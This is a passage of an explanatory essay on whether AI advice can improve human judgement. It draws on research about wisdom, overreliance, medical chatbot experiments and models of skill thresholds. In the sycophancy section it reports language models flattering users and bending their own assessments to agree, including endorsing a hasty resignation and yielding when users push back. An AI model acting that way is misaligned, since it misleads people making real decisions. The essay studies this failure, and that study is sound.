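# Whether AI can make people wiser: the judgement a person needs before AI can correct their errors

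## What it would mean for AI to make a person wiser

People now bring questions about their own lives to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. They ask whether to take a job, how to settle a quarrel or whether to move to another country. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people wanted advice on what to do next in roughly 6% of the conversations the company sampled with Claude, its LLM, and that 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers. Psychologists, computer scientists and writers on AI safety have begun to ask whether such advice can make people wiser, or whether people need a fair amount of good judgement before it can help them at all.

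An accountant might ask an LLM whether she should resign from the firm where she has worked for eight years. She has fallen out with her manager and has enough savings for about two months. A good reply could benefit her in three ways that are easy to confuse.

She could make a better decision this time. The AI brings up her savings and suggests that she find another job before she gives notice. She does, and avoids a few months without pay. She doesn't have to understand why the advice was good to benefit from it, and she would have benefited just as much from a lucky coin toss that led her to the same decision.

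She could end up better informed. She learns how much notice her contract requires, how long people in her line of work usually look for a job, and what happens to her pension. She remembers these facts after the conversation, but she may weigh them as badly as she used to weigh her guesses.

Or she could judge better next time. Working through the reply, she notices that she made up her mind in the week of the quarrel and listed only reasons for going. Two years later, she and her brother disagree about selling their mother's house. Without consulting an AI, she waits until she is calm and tries to state his side before she answers him.

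Only better judgement of this kind makes her wiser. It is a *retained gain*, an improvement in judgement that remains when the AI is gone. A quiz can test whether she is better informed, but testing whether she is wiser requires giving her a new problem without the AI. Her decisions can even improve while her judgement gets worse. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did better with an AI's help, but once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it. A bad decision can also lead to better judgement. The accountant may resign, regret it, work out what she overlooked, and be a better judge of such things for the rest of her life.

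### What psychologists mean by wisdom

The accountant can't use a formula to decide whether to go. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving problems like hers. It calls them *intractable*, meaning that they can't be solved with analytic techniques such as optimisation. Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, led the work. In *How to make wise AI systems*, the university's announcement of the article, Johnson describes wisdom as "the mental skills needed to handle life's challenges", which is something more than knowledge or intelligence.

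A problem can be intractable in several ways at once, and most of them apply to the accountant's. Her salary and her evenings with her children have no common unit (the article's word is *incommensurable*). A new career may change what she wants, so she may no longer have the preferences on which she based the decision. She can't list everything that might happen if she resigns, let alone put a probability on each outcome. Small accidents, such as who happens to read her application, may have large effects. The job market shifts while she is deciding, and if she has never worked for herself, her experience is a poor guide to self-employment. Other problems have a best answer that a computation could find in principle, but only with more computing resources than anyone has.

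On this account, people manage such problems with two layers of strategy. *Object-level strategies* produce candidate answers. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a little of the available information, such as "put family first" or "avoid the worst case". Others are narratives, which are causal stories about how things will go, or formal procedures such as the risk scores that doctors use. But these strategies conflict. The accountant would stay if she followed "look before you leap" and resign tomorrow if she followed "he who hesitates is lost".

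So she needs a second layer, *metacognitive strategies*, to manage the first. She uses these to get the information that an object-level strategy needs, to choose between strategies that conflict, and to check that the result isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues focus mostly on a group of these strategies that they call *perspectival metacognition*. It includes intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and does not know), imagining several ways in which events could unfold, and noticing how the present situation resembles or differs from earlier ones. It also includes looking for other people's perspectives, balancing their interests, and being willing to defer to someone who knows better.

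One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, asks for his view, considers whether something unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant, and in the end adopts his view. Each of these steps is part of taking advice, and each is a piece of wisdom in the article's sense.

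Other accounts emphasize different aspects of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats it as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, the MORE Model stresses the psychological resources people use to cope with life's challenges, and Balance Theory defines it as using one's skills for the common good. Most models treat concern for others as central, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, and a definition based on metacognition leaves it out.

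The part about handling hard problems, though, is what matters for how AI affects its users. *Judgement* is the ability to tell better answers and courses of action from worse ones when no rule settles the matter. *Wisdom* is good judgement about problems that calculation cannot settle, including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Johnson and colleagues point out that most people have moments of both wisdom and folly, so neither judgement nor wisdom is limited to a rare elite.

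A gain that lasts without the AI still matters when the AI is always at hand, because a person needs judgement to use it. Johnson and colleagues, whose main subject is how to build wise AI, leave open what such use would do to people. They might hand over their metacognitive work to machines and grow less wise, or a wise AI might act as a prosthesis that improves the decisions they make with it. Even with a very wise AI, the accountant has to think of asking it and know what to do with the reply.

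### Metacognition, overreliance and sycophancy

*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A reader monitors her thinking when she realises that she hasn't taken in a paragraph, and controls it when she rereads the paragraph. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the concept in the late 1970s, and *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the use of systems such as LLMs.

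Confidence is a large part of monitoring, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the match between how sure a person is overall and how often she is right. *Resolution* is the degree to which she is surer when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose the accountant answers ten questions about employment law, gets seven right, and puts her confidence at 70% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her resolution is zero, so she can't use her confidence to pick out the three answers she should check with an adviser.

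Questions about employment law have right answers, and a person can check her own answers against them. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this kind of checking from perspectival metacognition, which involves coordinating standpoints that can't simply be marked right or wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that researchers dispute how far metacognitive ability carries over from one field to another. A person who can tell exactly where her knowledge of tax law ends may therefore be unable to do the same for her marriage. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite evidence that teaching improves metacognitive abilities.

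*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's answer when it would have been better to use one's own or check further. Researchers usually define it slightly more narrowly, as accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision that one should have kept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance, unlike trust, is a behaviour. A person can doubt an AI and still go along with it because she is short of time.

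The opposite failure is *underreliance*, which means ignoring correct advice, perhaps because a person overrates their own judgement or recently saw the AI make a mistake. In medicine or programming, an observer can often tell whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little. Choices about how to live have no agreed answer to check against, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that overreliance is harder to detect in these choices and may matter more.

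*Sycophancy* is a fault in the AI, a tendency to sacrifice accuracy in order to agree with or flatter its user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a user's false claim from praise of the user. In the accountant's case, a sycophantic reply would resemble one of Anthropic's examples, in which the model agrees that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

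Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, widened the idea to *social sycophancy*, in which the model affirms a person's actions, perspective or self-image. This can happen even when the model contradicts her. For example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model gives her the reassurance she hoped for by replying that she did what was right for her. This is hard for her to notice in a single answer, because a personal question has no established correct answer to compare it with.

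Researchers disagree about what should count as sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that common measures of social sycophancy mistake a considerate manner for deference. In their view, a reply is sycophantic if the model changes its own judgement to suit the user. Their example is a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate as bad. A reply that acknowledges the poem's appeal and then names its flaws is *receptive* but still independent, whereas "I like the poem" is sycophantic even if said curtly. By the same standard, a reply could sympathise at length with the accountant about her manager and still advise her against resigning.

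### The argument

These concepts are enough to state the argument that AI may be unable to help the people who most need to become wiser. The argument combines points from different writers, some of whom were arguing for other conclusions.

1. To correct her own errors with an AI's help, a person must ask for help, describe her situation, select the good advice from the reply, and act on it.
2. Each of these steps takes judgement.
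3. Below some level of judgement, using AI does not improve a person's judgement.
4. The judgement that the steps require is of the same kind as the judgement that the AI was meant to supply.
5. A person who does not want correction can block any of the steps.

The steps in premise 1 are harder than they look, as the accountant's case shows. She has to suspect that her plan may be flawed, or she will just ask the LLM to draft her resignation letter. She has to mention the savings and the quarrel, though neither may seem relevant to her. If the reply contains six considerations, she has to see which one decides the matter. Then she has to act on the advice by not resigning when she goes to work on Monday, even with her manager in the next room.

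Most of the support for the first two premises comes from Tankelevitch and colleagues, who compare the user of a generative AI system with a manager who delegates to a team. Both have to know what they want, break it into tasks they can explain, assess the results, and change the plan when it isn't working. Someone who writes an email to a senior colleague can adopt the right tone without putting it into words, but someone who asks an AI to write it has to know that the tone matters and say so. Users also need an accurate sense of how well they can judge the output. The paper's examples come from office work, programming and design. In the argument, their point is extended to self-correction, where the detail a person leaves out may be the mistake they need to find.

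Premise 3 goes further than the first two by asserting a *threshold*, a level of judgement below which using AI does not improve a person's judgement and above which it does. Without a threshold, judgement could help at every step and a person with half the judgement could get half the benefit. In the prize-winning essay *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong makes a claim of this form about organisations that build and run AI. A "wisdom explosion" would be a process in which people and AI systems become wiser together and use each gain to produce the next. Leong thinks that starting one probably takes "a minimum bar of wisdom", because the human operators are part of the system and poor input gives poor output. Premise 3 applies the same idea to one person and a chatbot.

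Daphne's case illustrates premise 4. Without humility she would never have consulted her colleague, and if she had been poor at seeing what was special about a case, she might have adopted his view where it didn't apply. But a person short of wisdom would want an AI to help her acquire these same qualities, humility and a sense of context. (Johnson and colleagues use Daphne to show what wisdom consists of, and do not draw this conclusion.) Plain information doesn't raise this difficulty, because the accountant can look up her notice period without already knowing it. Judgement has a *bootstrapping problem*, because recognising good advice seems to need the judgement that the advice is meant to supply.

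Premise 5 concerns the *unhelpful user*, a person of any skill level who withholds information, rejects correction or steers the AI towards agreement, on purpose or not. An accountant who has already decided to leave can ask only for reasons to do so, keep quiet about her savings, complain that the reply is negative, or close the window. Leong accepts that a more capable system could help unwise people see what they should be asking, but adds that "they might just ignore it". Anthropic describes a milder version, in which Claude's replies are sycophantic more often when users criticise its first assessment or supply a lot of one-sided detail.

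Leong also argues that wisdom makes it easier to acquire more wisdom, because a wiser person is better at telling wise advisers from unwise ones and at seeing which assumptions to question. Above the threshold, then, each correction would make the next one easier. Once the accountant has learned to distrust decisions she makes in anger, she asks sooner, mentions the quarrel without prompting, and finds the useful line in the reply more quickly. If both parts of the argument are right, two people who start just above and just below the threshold could use the same AI for years and end up much further apart.

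## Why access to good information does not amount to good judgement

If good information were enough for good judgement, the argument's first two premises would be false. Anyone with a phone can ask an LLM how long a notice period is or what causes chest pain, and the answer is often right. If people only had to read the answer, they would need little judgement to benefit from it.

### The ladder from data to wisdom

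Information science has a well-known model in which wisdom does grow out of information. Russell Ackoff, a management theorist, presented it in a 1988 address to the International Society for General Systems Research. He put wisdom at the top of a hierarchy, followed by understanding, knowledge, information and data. Most later writers leave out understanding and call it the DIKW hierarchy (data, information, knowledge, wisdom) or the knowledge pyramid.

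*The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) uses a weather station to explain the lower levels of the hierarchy from data to wisdom. The temperatures the station records each day are data. They become information when someone processes them to answer a question, for example by averaging the July readings. Knowledge, in Ackoff's sense, is know-how, which allows people to turn information into instructions. According to Bernstein's *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, Ackoff defined understanding as the ability to assess and correct errors, and wisdom as the ability to see the long-term consequences of an act and evaluate them against an ideal. Later writers dropped understanding from the hierarchy, although it is the level that includes self-correction.

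If each level is a refined form of the one below, a machine that supplies and filters information should carry people most of the way up. Ackoff himself didn't expect it to carry them to the top. He wrote that wisdom requires judgement, and that people would never be able to assign it to machines. (He also estimated that the average human mind is 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and "virtually no wisdom". Frické remarks that he seems to have plucked these numbers from thin air.)

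Frické's main objection is that refining one level does not produce the next. Records of a thousand dangerous rattlesnakes don't entail that all rattlesnakes are dangerous. A learner may read that leaning left turns a bicycle left and still fall off. Frické thinks the gap below wisdom is wider still, because wisdom belongs to a different category from everything beneath it. A person could know the facts and figures about every country without being wise. To be wise, a person needs knowledge that bears on practical and ethical problems, and has to act on it.

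A defender of the hierarchy could reply that Ackoff claimed only that the higher levels contain the lower ones, not that each level can be logically deduced from the one below. Frické grants that wisdom needs data, information and know-how. The hierarchy may therefore be acceptable as a list of what wisdom requires, but it does not explain how people become wise. Bernstein makes the related point that people can start from accurate information and still go wrong by misinterpreting it or reasoning badly.

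Frické also has the practical complaint that the hierarchy encourages people to collect data in the hope that it will one day answer something. He repeats Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he observed and left the notes to the Royal Society, where they were useless. Frické thinks people should begin with a question and use it to direct their search. On this view, a person needs judgement at the start, to decide what to ask, as well as at the end.

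According to Premise 1, the user has to notice that there is a question, describe the situation, choose among the answers, and apply the choice. The user gets good information in the middle of this sequence, and can fail before or after getting it.

### An experiment with ten medical cases

Medicine is a good place to look for such failures because doctors can say which answers were right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient in each case should consider.

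Each participant read one or two cases as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had a different LLM to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 answers.

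When given the full text of the cases, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, who had a search engine instead, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those participants.

### Noticing the question

Bean and colleagues gave every participant two questions to answer, so their study could not test whether people notice when they have something to ask. This gave participants an advantage over a person at home, who may not suspect that a headache is worth asking about and so may never open the chat window.

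A person may also ask the wrong question. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote cases in which the patient has already settled on a harmless explanation. One patient writes "leg sore maybe pulled it" and plans to massage the leg and go to work. The calf is swollen on one side after a long ride, and the patient uses hormonal contraception, so the important question is whether the patient has a blood clot. Hua and colleagues observe that patients often ask a surface question, such as whether they can sleep or have a drink. Their invented cases illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

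Several of Bean's participants narrowed the question they had been given by asking the LLM mostly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" This limited what it could usefully reply.

### Describing the situation

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of case and model. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the LLM needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the LLM asked. One participant given a gallstones case left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, although all of this was in the text they had just read.

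A single detail could change GPT-4o's advice. Two participants with the brain-bleed case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A person without medical training may not think to mention how suddenly a headache began. Doctors question their patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, but in these conversations participants largely had to work that out themselves.

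This step made a relevant condition less likely to come up. One came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. When given the whole case, the same models identified one 94.7%, 99.2% and 90.8% of the time. Command R+ did worst when given the whole case and best in conversation, though the differences between the three in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

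### Choosing among the answers

A relevant condition appeared on the screen in roughly seven conversations out of ten, but the participants' success rate was under 34.5%, about half that. If they had been good at picking out the relevant condition, they would have lost fewer than half as many correct answers.

The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those conditions were right. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Someone who picked from the LLM's suggestions at random would have scored about 34%. Participants therefore showed only slight *discrimination*, which means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small given that participants had read the case and discussed it with an LLM.

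The scoring makes the result look stranger. A participant got credit for naming one relevant condition, no matter how many irrelevant ones stood beside it. Someone who copied out every condition the LLM mentioned, with no judgement whatever, would have succeeded about twice as often as the participants did. By trying to select, they threw away right answers along with wrong ones. (Copying the list would be less useful at home, where a patient with three possible illnesses still has to decide what to do.)

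Of the few participants who explained how they chose, two seem to have treated the LLM like a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Participants also tended to be more confident in their answers about urgency when they were right, so they had some ability to monitor their own judgement. Most still chose the wrong course of action.

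Even people with medical knowledge can have trouble spotting an AI's mistakes. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI is "often most useful where we're already expert enough to spot its mistakes". But Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and in both conditions did worse than the AI alone. Radiologists can know a great deal about X-rays and still lack the separate judgement of when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

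### Applying the choice

The experiment came closest to testing whether people can apply advice when it asked participants to choose a course of action. Alone, the LLMs chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so their own advice on this question was often poor. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The rate across all participants was 43.0%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

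The control group was clearly better than the LLM users at naming what might be wrong, but no better at deciding what to do about it. This suggests that better information does not lead to better decisions by itself. Another possible explanation is that the LLMs made up for their users' poorer grasp of the case by recommending a service outright.

In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off not using chatbots". Their figures support this for naming conditions, but they found no significant difference for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient.

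Even participants who chose correctly only had to record their choice on a form. None had to ring for an ambulance at two in the morning and risk looking foolish, or explain to an employer why they were at the hospital. Because the patients were invented, the experiment did not test whether people would act on the advice.

### How much of the failure was the users'

The LLMs were plainly responsible for some of the failures. In two of the 30 conversations, an LLM began with a correct response and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it wrote about little except a side detail, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants were all in the UK. And if only about a third of the suggested conditions were right, users had poor options to choose from.

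The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients and consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did but far less often than the models alone. More than half of the gap between people and the models alone appeared without any human in the conversation. GPT-4o had instructions to talk like someone with no medical knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out users' lack of medical knowledge as a cause. It does suggest that information gets lost in conversation even when nobody is tired, careless or proud.

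The experiment has other limits. The participants were not in pain and had nothing at stake beyond a payment of £2.25. The cases were common conditions, so results might differ for rarer illnesses. The experiment supports premise 1 well, since participants missed correct answers both because of how they described the case and because of how they chose from the reply. It supports premise 2 less well. Choosing well among conflicting suggestions seems to take judgement, but although the researchers asked participants about their education, medical expertise and experience with LLMs, they did not measure judgement, so we don't know whether participants with better judgement missed fewer correct answers.

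### What newer models do

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have appeared since. A model that asked good questions could take over part of the user's task of describing the problem. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three current models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases in which the patient begins with a vague or misleading message and reveals the danger later. They ran each case once per model. In nine of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

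In eight of the 12 first replies, the models asked at least three questions that bore on urgency, but they often gave advice in the same reply. Hua and colleagues print ChatGPT's reply to a vomiting patient who suspected food poisoning. It starts with advice to take sips of water and eat toast and bananas, then lists warning signs, and ends with its questions. A sick person may well stop reading before reaching them. The patient in the matching test case has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so an upset stomach could be an emergency.

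The researchers then repeated the 12 conversations with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. The models always asked questions before advising, and every first reply included at least three about urgency. But the instruction was less effective at getting them to ask the question that mattered most. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked at the outset about chronic illness or medication, which would have revealed the diabetes. None had done so without the instruction.

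The models had less trouble correcting dangerous plans. When a patient announced one, such as going to sleep despite alarming symptoms, the models objected in eight of nine conversations without the instruction and in all nine with it. These models usually address a mistake once it appears in the conversation, but the user still has to reveal it.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Webster, Virmani and colleagues at Google tested the questioning approach on people who had health questions of their own. They built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context before it answers. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated it as more helpful, more relevant and better fitted to their concerns than an ordinary assistant. People seem willing to wait a few turns for an answer if they find the questions relevant. But these ratings don't show whether the answers were better, since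 a user who can't tell good advice from bad may rate both highly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, by having it choose between four lettered options without asking clarifying questions. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), they found that it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that these test conditions affect the failure rate, because a model can ask questions in a real conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a user and a model could have reached the right answer together.

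*CARE-Bench* also highlights that advice can be hard to apply. A reply can mix self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions so thoroughly that the reader doesn't know what to do now, even though every sentence is relevant. Better medical knowledge in the model would not fix this.

Newer models' higher test scores don't establish that the gap has closed. In several of Bean and colleagues' cases, a model answered more than 80% of the related medical exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its human users succeeded. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given case also didn't predict how well people would do on it. Hua and colleagues also relied on scripted and simulated patients, so their results show how newer models behave but not how much better people do with them. None of these later studies gave human users the same cases with and without a newer model,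 the comparison needed to show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Questions without a right answer

Bean and colleagues could count correct answers because their doctors had revised the cases until they agreed on the answers. No panel could establish a correct answer for the accountant in this way. Two sensible friends who know all the facts might, without either being mistaken, disagree about whether she should go.

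This probably makes it harder for her to describe her situation. A doctor knows that the onset of a headache matters, and a designer can tell a model to ask about it. Nobody has a standard list of questions for someone who wants to leave a firm after eight years. The deciding factor may be something she would never think to report, such as a wish to see her manager sorry. She will also get less feedback. A patient can learn from a scan that the first guess was wrong, but the accountant will never see how things would have gone if she had stayed.

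But she has an advantage over Bean's participants, who were playing strangers with illnesses they mostly knew little about. She knows her work, her family and her temper far better than an LLM can. If it suggests that she talk to her manager, she may have good reason to think this would make matters worse, but she may also be avoiding a conversation she dreads. In the medical experiment, the researchers could use the doctors' list to check whether a participant was right to reject a suggestion. To test her decision the same way, they would first have to settle what it means to choose well.

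## The claim that there is a threshold of judgement

Premise 3 is that AI does not improve a person's judgement if that judgement is below some level, and it implies that AI does improve judgement above that level. The premise would be false if AI helped everybody a little, helped nobody, helped people with poor judgement most, or gave a benefit that grew steadily with judgement. Bean and colleagues' participants lost right answers during the process, but this doesn't establish a threshold, because a person can lose many at each step and still benefit overall.

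"Does not improve" could mean that judgement below the threshold stays the same or that it gets worse. On the milder reading, people below the threshold miss the benefit but lose nothing. On the stronger reading, each use of the AI worsens their judgement and improves the judgement of people above the threshold, so two people who start close together on either side of it end up far apart.

### Versions of the claim

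The threshold could be a level of ability or a level of willingness. A person who lacks the ability may want correction but fail to get it because he can't tell a good objection from a bad one. A person who lacks the willingness could find the flaw in her own plan within a minute but would rather not look. Teaching might help the first person but would do little for the second, and the reverse is true of a large enough prize for the right answer. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. If the accountant leaves her savings out of the conversation, she may not have seen that they matter, or she may have seen it and avoided the subject.

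The threshold could also be general or differ by subject. If it differs by subject, the accountant may be far above it when she asks about tax and below it when she asks about her manager. She could then learn from the conversations about tax what a sound correction looks like, and apply the same habit of checking when she asks about her manager. If the threshold is general, a person below it has no subject in which to learn this.

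Finally, the threshold could be fixed or could move as AI improves. A better AI might lower it by asking questions the accountant did not think of, or raise it by being so convenient that she stops thinking about such questions herself.

These choices greatly affect how strong a claim the premise is. If the threshold is general, fixed and a matter of ability, there are adults whose judgement no AI could ever improve. If it is specific to one subject, falls as AI improves and is a matter of willingness, the premise means little more than that people have to listen in order to learn.

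### The wisdom explosion and its minimum bar

In an essay posted in October 2024, Leong proposes the wisdom explosion as an alternative to the *intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical process in which an AI improves itself and each improved version is better at making the next. Leong thinks leading AI companies are aiming for an intelligence explosion and that this may be a grave mistake. Leong considers a wisdom explosion the safer goal and says it could take place inside one organisation or across several working together.

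Leong uses the minimum bar to argue that this goal is safer. More capable AI favours reckless groups, because racing ahead brings them resources while responsible people are still working out how to act. Leong expects wisdom technology to favour the responsible, because reckless groups would value it less and the minimum bar would hold them back.

Yet Leong suspects that the threshold is low, and that meeting it is mostly a matter of "not being so ideological that you are unable to break out of an attractor". An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a push. If the accountant is convinced that her manager is out to get her, she can read a friendly email as manipulation and a cold one as proof, so she keeps her belief whatever the manager writes. This kind of threshold depends more on willingness to reconsider than on ability, so a modest person of ordinary intelligence would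 meet it while a brilliant ideologue would not.

The low bar may not serve its purpose well, because if most responsible groups can clear it, many reckless ones probably can too. Leong also allows that reckless groups might clear it with more time or a more capable AI, so capability can partly make up for missing wisdom. They might even acquire wisdom technology, realise how foolish they have been and change their ways. If they can, starting below the bar doesn't stop people from becoming wiser. Leong presents these ideas as preliminary notes, without evidence, and leaves open whether the idea of a wisdom explosion is coherent.

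Work on training AI systems offers a stricter notion of a threshold. In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano 2019, first published in 2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks how far a weak reasoner can get by working with many copies of itself. Suppose a question-answering system can't answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but can answer how people measure solubility and how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. A person can get the answer by asking it these simpler questions and combining the replies.

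Christiano defines an *obstruction* as a division of all possible reasoners into a lower and an upper group, where this procedure never makes a member of the lower group the equal of anyone in the upper group. As a possible example, he imagines people who have never encountered calculus, who each work for a single day, and who must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could learn the theory in a day, so the group would have to understand it without any member doing so. Christiano says this sounds hard but doesn't claim it is impossible.

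A related post, *Universality and security amplification*, raises the same question about a deliberately limited reasoner, asking whether enough copies of it would become arbitrarily capable or get stuck. The post separates a lack of knowledge from an inability to use what others know. A group that has forgotten its French can still tell people to consult a dictionary. Someone who knows no employment law can likewise look it up, so the troubling threshold would be in her ability to use what she finds. An AI adviser also differs from Christiano's copies because it has already learned calculus, and a person who works with it isn't limited to what people like her could work out together.

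### Solvers and helpers

A threshold can arise even among people who are perfectly good at using AI, if they decide for themselves how much to learn. In *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, the economist Eric Gao (2025) models students in this position. The AI solves problems up to a certain difficulty, its frontier, with a fixed probability, and can't solve harder ones. A student can solve every problem up to her own level, and students differ in how much effort they need to raise that level. Each student weighs this effort against the number of problems that she and the AI can solve between them.

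Suppose the AI can attempt the easiest three quarters of the problems and gets half of those right. A student who learns to solve one more problem below this frontier gains only half a problem on average, because the AI would have solved it half of the time. Beyond the frontier, every problem she learns to solve counts in full. Students who find learning hard therefore stop below the frontier and use the AI as a *solver*, which does some problems they can't. Those who find learning easy go past the frontier and use it as a *helper*, so that learning takes less effort, but they never need it to solve a problem for them. Gao proves that a single level of aptitude divides the two groups and that there is a gap in ability between students just below that level and students just above it.

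The jump can be large. Suppose the effort of learning equals half the square of the share of problems that a student masters (a formula chosen for this example, not Gao's). The benefit, minus effort, is then the same whether the student masters half of the problems or all of them. A student who finds learning slightly harder than this masters slightly less than half, while one who finds it slightly easier masters them all.

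This resembles premise 3, but Gao's students are divided by the cost of learning. They don't have to tell good advice from bad, and those below the threshold still solve more problems with the AI than without it. If abilities are fixed, the least able gain most from the AI. But once students can choose how much to learn, solvers have less reason to learn, and they may end up less able on their own than if the AI had never existed.

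In this model, a more reliable AI tends to raise the threshold. If the AI got 90% of the problems below the frontier right, learning to solve one more of them would raise a student's expected score by only a tenth of a problem, and more students would stop there. The threshold can still fall if the AI also makes advanced learning much easier. Students who overrate the AI learn too little, but teachers can offset this with exams that forbid its use. If the AI is right half of the time and students believe it is right 80% of the time, such exams should carry 37.5% of the marks by Gao's formula. Gao calls the model extremely simplistic because it has a single scale of ability, and has not yet tested it on data.

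### Skill lost through reliance

Habit can also create a threshold, even if nobody weighs the pros and cons. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does many similar tasks and delegates some of them to an AI. Her skill grows when she does the work herself and decays when she delegates. She delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own, and less when they are worse. Low skill therefore leads her to delegate more, practise less and lose more skill, while high skill leads her to practise more and rely on the AI less. In the long run, nearly everyone in the model ends up either fully skilled and independent or unskilled and wholly reliant on the AI.

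Whether a person moves towards dependence or full skill depends on both her current skill and how much she delegates to the AI. When the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other settings are Huang and Vishnoi's defaults, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a third of her tasks is exactly on the line between the two outcomes. She moves towards dependence if she delegates slightly more, and reaches full skill if she delegates slightly less. A novice who delegates very little can also reach full skill, and an expert who delegates enough can move towards dependence.

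If people delegate a fixed share of their tasks, the threshold disappears. For example, if everyone always delegates a third, everyone's skill settles at 0.5, wherever it started. People end up at different skill levels only when falling skill leads them to delegate more, which lowers their skill further. A better AI makes this decline more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a person with the same skill reaches the threshold when she delegates just a ninth of her tasks.

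Huang and Vishnoi present their model as an account of possible patterns, not a calibrated description of people. It fits the accountant poorly because it depends on a teacher or grader who keeps showing her whether her work or the AI's was better. It also leaves out advice. In the model, a person either does a task or hands it to the AI, and never has to decide whether to believe the AI's answer.

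Other models of this kind put the threshold in different places. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has a "minimum viable capability" below which people decline, but once AI assistance passes a critical intensity, people decline from any starting level. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), simulated people keep most of their ability until the AI's capability reaches about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then lose it rapidly. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people split into groups with high and low unaided skill, unless they often reconsider whether to use AI. Equations that contain a threshold are evidently easy to write, so experiments are needed to find out whether people have one.

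### A small model of taking advice

A model is relevant to premise 3 only if it includes a step where a person decides whether to accept what the AI tells her. The models above lack that step. The following original model illustrates it with invented numbers.

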